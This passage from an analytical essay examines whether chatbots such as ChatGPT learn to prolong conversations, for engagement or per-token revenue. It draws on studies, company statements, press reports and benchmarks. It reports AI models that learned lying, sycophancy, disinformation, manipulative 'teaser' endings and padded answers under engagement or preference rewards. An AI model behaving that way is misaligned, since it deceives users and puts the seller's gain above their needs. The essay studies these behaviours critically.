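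These results may not apply to closing lines, for two reasons. No real people took part, although ratings from real people contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic update a few months later. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so a teaser had little chance to work. The researchers tried up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable. Their method was therefore poorly suited to discovering teasers, and the absence of teasers from the results is weak evidence about what longer training would produce.

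### Training to win an audience

The training reward can also come from competition for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news events. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the preferred versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

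The trained models beat their original versions only narrowly. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time and Llama's sales pitches 55.9%. In a check, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

Some of the texts also became less honest, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. After Qwen was trained with the audience's comments, the share of its social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper reports this as an increase of 188.6%, which is correct but sounds larger than the absolute rise of about three posts in a hundred. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which is not in the product description.

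Some of El and Zou's results don't fit their view that models become more successful by becoming less honest. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won almost exactly half of their contests, which is no improvement, but its misleading claims still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The audience can hardly have been rewarding deception in that case. The training may just have made the writing more like advertising in general.

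The training method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The abstract instead pairs the 6.3% gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from a different method.

### None of these rewards is a bill

These four projects differ in what people chose to reward, what behaviour appeared without anyone asking for it, and whether the reward could have favoured an invitation to continue.

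| Work | Reward that people chose | Habits that emerged | Could the reward favour an invitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | The user sends another message | Not analysed | Yes, directly |
| *Leveraging Implicit Feedback* | Longer conversations | More controversial or unfriendly replies | Yes, directly |
| Williams and colleagues | Good feedback within one or two exchanges | Lying, harmful encouragement, needless questions | Only if the user liked it almost at once |
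| El and Zou | An audience prefers one text to another | Some false or inflated claims | Hardly, because the audience cannot reply |

There is therefore stronger evidence that training leads models to unplanned ways of earning a reward than that it leads them to teasers in particular. The two projects that rewarded longer conversations were the most likely to produce teasers, but one didn't examine its chatbot's tactics and the other reported on tone. The models were also small and are now old. Larger models might learn subtler tactics, or their safety training might hold up better, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

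None of the rewards was revenue per token. Conversation length comes closest, but rewarding it would favour somewhat different answers. If a 500-token question has a complete answer of 600 tokens, a model could give that answer, pad it to 1,200 tokens, or hold something back so that the user has to ask again and receives another 600 tokens. At the earlier prices, the customer would pay about 1.1 cents for the complete answer, 2.0 cents for the padded one and 2.3 cents for the two-part one. A reward for conversation length would favour only the two-part answer, because the other two each take one turn. A reward based on the bill would also favour padding.

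The bill also grows faster than the number of turns. In the same example, going from two turns to three makes the conversation 50% longer and about 62% more expensive. Training on revenue would thus push towards long conversations slightly harder than Chai's method did. But users who see the price of each turn may stop sooner. Chai's data can't show how strong this reaction would be, because when De Freitas and colleagues examined the app, it earned its money from advertising and paid extras, so another message cost most users nothing.

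Chai rewarded long conversations but did not charge users per token, so its results are evidence about engagement, not per-token pricing. To isolate the effect of pricing, a researcher could train two copies of one model on feedback from the same kind of users, rewarding one for the seller's profit under a per-token price and the other for the seller's profit under a flat fee.

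## What do AI companies say and reveal about optimising for engagement?

Chai Research says it selected its chatbot's replies to make conversations longer. The companies behind the best-known assistants say they do not want to do this, but most of their promises would still let them choose a model because its users come back more often.

### OpenAI's promises

In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced a pop-up during long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break. OpenAI still counts return visits as a sign of usefulness, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to "subscribe for the long haul". It says that whether people did what they came for matters more than time spent, but it doesn't explain in the post how it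 finds this out.

When someone asks about a personal decision, such as whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give a verdict. This will lengthen the conversation, but OpenAI's stated reason is that such decisions belong to the user. Anyone counting ChatGPT's questions as evidence of engagement tactics would have to count these separately.

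OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. The company added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) bars models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers", and neither users nor developers can override this. OpenAI gives the example of a free user who is short of money and curious about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough.

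This rule limits what the model may aim at. Ratings and A/B tests could still favour a model that ends every answer with an offer, and preventing that would require a rule about how OpenAI trains and selects models. In March 2026, OpenAI described the section as a commitment about its own intentions, covering revenue and "non-beneficial time-on-site", although the October text doesn't mention time spent. If OpenAI measures benefit by return visits, the commitment would also allow a teaser that brings people back the next day.

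The October edition comes closest to addressing per-token pricing where it advises models to minimise side effects. OpenAI notes there that "simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money", which would also apply to padding and needless turns. But the remark ends a list about purchases, emails and deleted files, and the examples below it concern email and personal data rather than long answers.

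OpenAI doesn't treat every offer of further help as a fault. In one reply it presents as a good example, the assistant declines to reproduce a children's book for copyright reasons and offers a summary, a character list or an analysis of the themes. The offer is sensible because the user can't have what they asked for. In March 2026, OpenAI also advertised shorter exchanges, promoting GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for paying ChatGPT users, as able to deliver what they asked for "with less back and forth". Most of those users pay a flat fee, so OpenAI has a financial interest in keeping their exchanges short.

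### Anthropic's case against advertising

In its 2026 statement *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads. It argues that even ads shown separately from the answers would give it a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. In its view, these measures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", and the most useful exchange may be one that settles the request "without prompting further conversation". Anthropic links this position to Claude's Constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, guides Claude's training and includes helpfulness as a core principle.

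Anthropic does not apply the same reasoning to its own income. It says this income comes from "enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions", but its enterprise customers pay per token, so longer conversations can earn it more without any advertising. It also warns that ads could have unpredictable effects, because researchers are still learning how models turn the goals they are given into behaviour. This is a good argument that applies equally to token revenue. Anthropic also does not say in the statement which measures it uses to choose between versions of Claude.

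The statement was part of a commercial contest in which Anthropic also bought a Super Bowl advertisement attacking OpenAI's move into advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's ads "clearly dishonest" in a reply that PPC Land quotes, and said OpenAI's most important principle for advertising ruled out what they depicted. He addressed the form ads take in a conversation, but not Anthropic's broader argument that a company funded by ads has a reason to want more visits, however tastefully it presents the ads.

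### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user signals changing a model's style is the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. By then, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI built each update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them.

The April update added the reward signal based on users' ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

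OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B tests. Some expert testers had doubts, but these were more about the model's tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether the testers' vague doubts outweighed the good test results, and it released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

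The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored users' reactions over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction from then on.

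In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before its general release.

OpenAI wrote these accounts of its own mistake within days, and they may leave things out. But it had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its testers, so the admission is good evidence that users' reactions decided the release. It is less clear which reactions mattered most, because OpenAI's A/B tests cover usage patterns as well as ratings. The new reward signal measured approval, which favours flattery more directly than it favours long conversations. The promised test for sycophancy might not detect a teaser, and in March 2026 OpenAI had to reduce teaser-style phrasing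 in a later model.

### What reporters learned

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes emails that Altman and other leaders received in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails came before the April update, so withdrawing that update could not have removed everything that had produced such conversations. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

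Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times describes that model as "too eager to keep the conversation going". Nothing in OpenAI's own account comes as close to describing the offers and questions at the end of ChatGPT's answers, but the wording is the newspaper's, and the team may have been worried about something else.

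The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI wrote of positive signals from users and the Times identified return visits as one of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further in summarising the investigation, saying that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. If OpenAI trained the model for that purpose, it deliberately optimised for engagement. The details OpenAI has confirmed suggest a less direct process, in which user ratings shaped the training and usage data helped OpenAI decide which version to release. In that case, the model's tendency to prolong conversations could have emerged without anyone choosing it.

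The Decoder also reports that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These are cases that reporters found, so they can't show how common such crises are or how many ChatGPT caused.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT and delay other products. Newsday lists speed, reliability and personalisation as the priorities in his memo. An article that Low (2025) reposted on his blog, apparently from The Wall Street Journal, connects the effort to user feedback. According to the article, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on such feedback and could now benefit from the other effects. The article also reports that relying on feedback had significantly increased ChatGPT's daily users, which an unnamed person who had worked on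 the model called a "'wow' bump". That person gave no figure, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the increase itself is more credible because it matches what the Times reported about users returning.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had also aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed. A person who sends one message a week counts towards this target as much as a person who sends 500, so the target, like a flat subscription, rewards return visits rather than longer conversations.

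OpenAI looks worse than its rivals here partly because it publicly explained its mistake and reporters interviewed dozens of its staff. Anthropic's statement about advertising is a promise, and it reveals less about how the company makes decisions.

### Do return visits measure usefulness?

OpenAI justifies counting return visits by arguing that people come back to things that help them. This is a good argument because ChatGPT has several free rivals, so people who find it useless can easily leave. Return visits are also harder to inflate than message counts. In Chai's tests, the scoring model that lengthened chats the most did the least for retention.

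The April update is strong evidence against relying on return visits. If the Times is right, users were more likely to return to a version that OpenAI withdrew within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI could argue that a longer test might have shown people tiring of the flattery, but the update was withdrawn too soon to tell.

The choice of period also matters. Suppose someone brings ChatGPT ten tasks a month, each on a different day. If one version answers them all completely, the user is pleased enough to bring two more tasks on two other days, which makes 12 days of use. If another version leaves a gap in three of the ten answers, the user comes back on three otherwise free days to fill them, which makes 13.

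| Measure over one month | Complete answers | Answers with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 12 | 10 |
| Days on which the user was active | 12 | 13 |
| User was active at least once | Yes | Yes |

Daily activity is higher for the worse version, and monthly activity is the same for both. Over a year, monthly activity might become higher for the better version if people gave up on the one with gaps. Long-term retention is therefore better evidence of usefulness than daily use, but it takes longer to measure. OpenAI updated the style of ChatGPT's Instant models in January, February, March and May 2026, so a 12-month result would describe a version that it had already replaced several times.

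Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a flattering model badly harms one user in 100,000. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, so that would be 5,000 people. An A/B test with 50,000 users would more likely than not include none of them. If it did include one, and that person became absorbed in the chatbot and returned every day, their daily use would improve the test's results.

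A company could check whether return visits track usefulness in its own products. It could go back to past A/B tests, ask users a week later whether each version had solved their problem, and see whether the versions that solved more problems also brought more people back. Return visits might track usefulness for coding questions but not for conversations about loneliness, and the company would then know where not to rely on them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but its post gives no results.

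Anthropic is right that frequent use and helpfulness can diverge. A sharp fall in return visits is still a useful warning that something has gone wrong, but a rise is harder to interpret, particularly when expert testers dislike the new version.

### Where the money came from

The evidence from OpenAI supports the claim that engagement influences how models answer, but it doesn't show that per-token pricing does. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing or a flat fee, so an extra turn usually cost OpenAI money. The company still had good reasons, unrelated to selling tokens, to want people to return, including future subscriptions and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, the need to justify its valuation to investors.

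A style chosen for ChatGPT's users can also reach customers who pay by the token. OpenAI says its February and May 2026 updates to the style of its Instant models applied to both ChatGPT and the version it sells to developers. The May update reduced overly long answers, which would have lowered OpenAI's revenue per answer from developers who kept asking the same questions.

The release notes also describe a change that benefits a company charging flat fees. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning at two of its settings in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Shorter reasoning also generally costs less to run. The same update accidentally shortened reasoning at the Extended setting, which is for people who want more reasoning. OpenAI took 25 days to restore that setting, but it began withdrawing the sycophantic update after four days.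 It may have been slower to notice the fault that saved it money. But slightly shorter reasoning is also much harder to notice than flattery, so these two cases can't show whether money made the difference.

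## How common are inviting endings, and what caused ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026?

Complaints about chatbots' closing lines had reached the press by September 2025, when Lila Shroff wrote about "chatbait" in The Atlantic. In her test, ChatGPT kept offering new techniques for headache relief, each supposedly quicker than the last. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025), a summary of her article, gives the example "Want a 1-minute migraine hack?" Shroff also found similar tactics outside OpenAI's products, in chatbots that messaged her on Instagram.

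Two academics, Grosser and Søren Pold, had also studied how ChatGPT affirms users and nudges them to continue. Grosser describes the study in *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*. They call the pattern "designed to keep users talking", but a study of the interface can't show what OpenAI intended.

A larger wave of complaints came in March 2026. On 7 March, ChatGPT users compared examples on Reddit, including the haircut teaser described earlier and an offer to reveal a "foolproof method" that fashion photographers use. MediaCat UK reports that some users never got the promised information, or concluded that it didn't exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides to stopping the teasers.

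Some endings are hard to classify as either proactive offers or teasers. After the heart valve answer, ChatGPT listed further topics, ending with celebrities who had had the surgery, and added that there were quite a few. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse*, the writer admits that this made him curious and warns that a reader could easily lose half an hour to it. The ending was a proactive offer because the answer was already complete, but it relied on curiosity as a teaser does. He saw similar endings after almost every answer, though this is one user's impression rather than a count.

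### Testing the models without ChatGPT's instructions

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, provides some counts of inviting endings. Its author, who was about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran eight models without a system prompt on random questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test requests for chatbots. Another model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the answers into categories.

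None of the 864 answers contained a teaser. The last column of the table shows the highest true teaser rate consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence.

| Model | Answers | Proactive offer | Just answered or asked for clarification | Highest compatible teaser rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% | 4.4% |
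| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% | 1.5% |

Proactive offers were common, and the gap between Google's models and OpenAI's two smallest is far too large to be chance. The smaller differences mean little. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made six offers in 33 answers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 35%. Almost a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers fit none of the categories (offer, teaser, simple answer or request for clarification), and the post doesn't describe what those answers contained.

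GPT-5 mini classified three answers as teasers, but the author read them and reclassified all three. The post doesn't mention a manual check of the other 861 answers, so GPT-5 mini may have missed some teasers. Each test was a single question and answer, so the tests couldn't detect teasers that appear only later in a conversation.

The second test used the question "How can I rake my yard?", which often produced teasers in ChatGPT. The author ran it 450 times on GPT-5 models without a system prompt and got no teasers, so a true rate above about 0.7% is unlikely. This test is more informative than the one with random questions because the author still got teasers from the same question in ChatGPT on 16 March.

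Both results depend on what counts as a teaser. When OpenAI announced that it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing", it gave "If you want…" as one example, but ordinary offers often begin that way too. If many of GPT-5.4 mini's 142 offers did, they would fit OpenAI's description, even though the author found no teasers.

### Was a system prompt responsible?

The author infers that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers. They never appeared without a system prompt, they seemed to start in several models at once, and by 17 March they seemed to have stopped in all of them. A company can change the instructions for many models in a day, whereas each model would normally have to learn the habit separately in training. The author describes the timing as speculative and acknowledges that training may have made the models prone to such endings.

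The raking test is good evidence that ChatGPT added something the bare models lacked, but it may not have been the system prompt. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's memories and custom instructions, and OpenAI may have been testing different versions of a model in ChatGPT.

The two products may not have been running the same version. *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI sells GPT-5.3 Instant to developers as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, a label that can move to a newer version. The post doesn't give dates for its 450 runs. If they came after OpenAI's update, and that update also covered the developer version, the lack of teasers may only show that the update worked.

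The random-question test has a similar gap. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, shows that GPT-5.4 mini didn't reach ChatGPT until 18 March, so the test's results for that model aren't evidence about the ChatGPT answers that people had complained about.

A prompt and a trained tendency could also have worked together. If OpenAI had instructed its models to "suggest a useful next step", one model might have ended with a plain offer and another, trained on ratings that favored lively endings, with a cliffhanger. Removing the instruction would then stop the cliffhangers, even though training had produced their style.

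A TechRadar writer's experience fits this possibility. The writer used ChatGPT's custom instructions to tell it to end answers cleanly and not suggest related topics. Suggestions became less frequent but didn't disappear. A trained habit could explain why they continued, but so could a conflicting line in OpenAI's own system prompt.

A better test would give GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude and Gemini the raking question with ChatGPT's actual system prompt before it. If all three produced teasers, the prompt would be enough to explain them. If only GPT-5.3-Chat did, the prompt would have brought out something specific to OpenAI's training. If none did, the cause would lie elsewhere in ChatGPT or in a different version of the model.

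### When the teasers began

The dates of the complaints weaken the case for a sudden start. The post links to four complaints on X, where each link contains a number that encodes the posting time. Two are from 14 March and one is from 10 March, but the fourth is from 8 February, more than three weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant. If that complaint is about the same habit, an instruction added in March can't have started it. Shroff's examples are five months older than that complaint.

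OpenAI's own advertising also contained such endings. Its launch announcement of 3 March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), compares GPT-5.2 Instant's and GPT-5.3 Instant's answers to several requests. Both models ended their answers to the three requests for information or advice, about archery, baseball and dating, by inviting another message. The two poems about a retiring mailman did not end this way.

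Some of the six invitations asked for details the model could use, such as the distance of the archery shot. The offers in the baseball answers were more like teasers. GPT-5.2 Instant offered to explain whether a player's contract improves competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". GPT-5.3 Instant offered to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, which it called "an interesting signal" about the sport's next phase. Both offers began with "If you want", a phrase OpenAI listed as teaser-style about two weeks later.

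OpenAI chose these answers to show how much GPT-5.3 Instant had improved. Elsewhere in the announcement it criticised the older model's tone, so it was paying attention to style, but it apparently saw nothing wrong with these endings. It also promised fewer "dead ends", by which it meant unnecessary refusals rather than conversations that stop.

These examples don't rule out a system prompt as the cause, because OpenAI may have generated them in ChatGPT with its usual instructions. They suggest that the habit grew gradually, and that GPT-5.2 Instant was already making offers that play on curiosity before these became more frequent or more blatant in early March. MediaCat UK and TechRadar both link the increase to the new models.

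New models could also explain why the teasers seemed to start everywhere at once. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking reached users around the same time, and OpenAI may have trained both on similar examples or ratings. A habit learned in training would then appear in both within days.

The quick end to the teasers doesn't show what caused them either. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day in April 2025, so it can remove a trained habit quickly if it has another version ready. The post also doesn't include how many times the author tried the raking question on 17 March. If the update had cut the teaser rate to 20%, five attempts would still produce no teasers about a third of the time.

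### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced the change around 16 March. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) quotes its note announcing an update to GPT-5.3 Instant with a better tone in follow-ups and less "teaser-style phrasing". The other two examples of such phrasing were "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* attributes the same wording to OpenAI's release notes.

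The note doesn't give a cause. An "update to GPT-5.3 Instant" could mean more training, a different version or new instructions. It also mentions only one model, whereas the LessWrong poster believed OpenAI had fixed several. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment. After the sycophantic update of 2025, by contrast, it published two explanations within days.

MediaCat UK suggests that the teasers may have spread because people in tests asked more follow-up questions when they saw them, which would be emergent engagement optimisation. OpenAI had an opportunity to select for this, because it ran online experiments with the model before launch, according to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The report mentions these experiments only in connection with safety, so it isn't known whether OpenAI also compared how long people kept talking.

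The system card doesn't include a test of closing offers or teasers, but it reports on clarifying questions in health conversations. GPT-5.3 Instant did 4.4% better than its predecessor at seeking context when important information was missing, and 10.1% worse at seeking it before referring someone for care. A developer that penalised every closing question would risk making the model even worse at seeking context before a referral.

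Outsiders may no longer be able to repeat the raking test in the app, because OpenAI (2026) replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default on 5 May and generally removes a model from ChatGPT 90 days after its successor arrives. OpenAI's internal records could still answer the question, because they would show when the system prompt changed and whether earlier versions of the model produced the same endings.

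### Where customers pay by the token

Most ChatGPT users don't pay by the token, which is evidence against pricing as the main cause of the teasers. No teasers appeared in the LessWrong tests of models that developers do pay for by the token, which is further evidence against it. If ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers, the connection to token sales is even weaker, because developers write their own system prompts.

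OpenAI's wish for more engagement may still have been a cause of the teasers. MediaCat UK quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who called ChatGPT's usage "a mile wide but an inch deep". By his figures, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. MediaCat UK suggests that better retention would help OpenAI attract advertisers.

The tests also don't rule out teasers in products built on these models. A company that builds a chat app normally adds a system prompt, and a prompt that asks for an "engaging" assistant may lead the model to write endings it never produces without one. The company would then be choosing the style, while the model's developer collected the token revenue.

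Per-token pricing is more likely to have affected proactive offers, since they were frequent in two of the models OpenAI sells to developers, but it can't explain most of the variation between models. OpenAI also charges by the token for GPT-5.3-Chat, which made offers in only 19% of its answers. Google and Anthropic use the same kind of pricing, and their models made offers in 6 to 18% of answers.

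GPT-5.4 mini and nano, the two models with the most offers, are also the smallest OpenAI models in the test. Small models usually cost less per token, so a seller using closing offers to raise revenue would have more reason to put them in its most expensive models. Differences in training are a simpler explanation, though the post has no evidence about how OpenAI trained either model.

In the earlier worked example, a 25-token offer that nobody accepted added about 3.6% to a developer's bill. If a model makes such an offer in 71% of its answers, as GPT-5.4 mini did, the average increase is about 2.5%.

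OpenAI can also vary ChatGPT's style by plan. According to Releasebot, an October 2026 update made GPT-6's chat answers more concise and less flattering for people on the free version and the cheap Go plan. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. The announcement doesn't mention closing offers, but OpenAI could vary those by plan too, so a test on a free account may not show what a paying customer sees.

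### Benchmarks of engagement hooks

Two benchmarks measure related behaviour more systematically. DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, tests chatbots for dark patterns. Huang and colleagues say it uses synthetic prompts, which may not resemble what people actually ask.

Huang and colleagues built EUDAIMONIA from real users' messages to ChatGPT. They searched 1.4 million English messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, using a series of increasingly capable models to find casual conversations in which ChatGPT had broken one of their rules. Removing duplicates and unsuitable cases left 322 messages. They added 647 rewritten versions of other messages, which kept the topic and tone but made violations easier to trigger.

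The researchers then gave every message to three older models. If any of them broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks across nine rules, one of which forbids engagement hooks. Huang and colleagues published the messages and the results for 22 models in May 2026 and later added four models released in September.

| Model | Checks violated, all nine rules |
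|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

These figures combine engagement hooks with very different faults, such as flattery or a chatbot's failure to make clear that it is an AI. The 26 models most often broke the rules on disclosing that they are AI (63%), presenting themselves as a replacement for human relationships (63%), and flattery (54%). Engagement hooks were less common, and they didn't depend on the rewriting, since models used them at least as often in reply to the real messages.

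The percentages don't show how often users encounter a violation, because the researchers selected messages that had already provoked one. Suppose one message in a hundred tends to provoke a hook, and a model answers 40% of those messages with a hook but uses none elsewhere. Its benchmark rate would be 40%, but users would see a hook in only 0.4% of its answers.

EUDAIMONIA would probably have missed most of the March teasers as well, because the researchers looked for casual conversation and filtered out most practical requests. The best-known teasers followed practical questions about haircuts or raking a yard. A model could do well on this benchmark and still hold back a step when answering a practical question.

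The benchmark covers later turns, which the LessWrong tests left out. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did. Grok 4.7 violated 20.1% of these checks and GPT-6 Astra 24.0%. These rates are higher than for opening messages partly because each check covers several replies, so a model has more chances to fail. The researchers kept these conversations private so that developers couldn't train on them. The models with the lowest rates on the public messages also did well on the private conversations.

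The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had high violation rates. Those from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60% from one version to the next. Their developers earn nothing per token when someone else runs the model, so their incentive to lengthen conversations should be weaker than that of a company that doesn't release its models. This is slight evidence against pricing as an explanation for bad social habits in general. But the developers also sell access themselves, and the comparison covers all nine rules, not just hooks.

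### Turning the suggestions off

ChatGPT users can reduce these endings themselves. TechRadar recommends a switch called "Follow-up suggestions" in the mobile app's settings, but doesn't report testing whether it changes the closing lines. It found no equivalent on the web, where users have to write a custom instruction instead. For the TechRadar writer, this made suggestions less frequent but didn't remove them. Both methods require users to notice the habit and look for a remedy, which people who find the endings tempting rather than annoying are unlikely to do.

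Developers can add an instruction to their system prompt, but they pay for those tokens on every request. At the prices in the earlier example, a 30-token instruction costs $0.00009 each time, while a 25-token offer costs about $0.00038. If software reads the answers and never accepts an offer, the instruction pays for itself only if the model would otherwise make an offer in at least 24% of its answers. It would save money at the rates for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, but not at GPT-5.3-Chat's 19%. If the instruction removed only half of the offers, the threshold would rise to 48%. Caching lowers the threshold considerably, because the instruction is the same on every request.

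## Do answers sold by the token grow longer?

A closing offer adds perhaps 25 tokens to an answer and earns the seller much more only if the user accepts it. Extra words in the answer itself add to the bill directly, so if selling by the token changes how models write, the effect would most likely appear as longer answers. But models can also learn to write at length for reasons unrelated to price.

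### How training came to favour long answers

When raters compare two answers in preference training, they often choose the longer one on merit, because it is more likely to contain the point they were looking for. Developers then usually train a reward model to predict these choices and score answers accordingly. The reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores for their length alone.

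Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 50 extra words, whatever they contain. A chatbot that already answers a question correctly can't gain more points from accuracy, but it can gain 0.6 points by adding 150 words. Training will then lengthen its answers even to easy questions.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence. Shen and colleagues (2023) found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't make the answers more helpful. Other researchers found the same preference in GPT-4 when they used it as a judge. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models arithmetic problems whose answers were already in the text. Models trained on human feedback did long calculations anyway, and often got the answer wrong as a result. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

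Uncertainty is another cause. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that models often use more words than they need even when asked to be concise, and that GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate, and models tended to give them when they were less sure.

Researchers first corrected for length in their tests. AlpacaEval, the source of the random questions in the LessWrong tests described earlier, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues (2024) estimated and removed the part of this win rate that came from length. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons with answers twice as long as the reference's might win only half of them at equal length. The correction brought the results closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. It removes the leaderboard's reward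 for padding, but a developer who trains on uncorrected preferences may still get longer answers.

Developers have also changed their finished products. OpenAI released an update in May 2026 to reduce overly long answers, and some models now have a setting that controls how much they write.

### Measuring the excess

To measure verbosity, someone has to decide how long an answer needs to be. For YapBench, a benchmark published in January 2026, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts. This is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model's score on each prompt is the number of characters it uses beyond the minimum:

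excess length = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the minimal answer)

A model that replies "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25 characters, so its excess is 12. The prompts fall into three groups, and the overall score is the average of the median excess in each group. The researchers tested 76 models from 2025 or earlier, without a system prompt. The table shows five of the ten least wordy models.

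| Model | Vague or empty message | Factual question | One line of code | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

The least wordy model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023. When the researchers asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts such as Jupiter's diameter.

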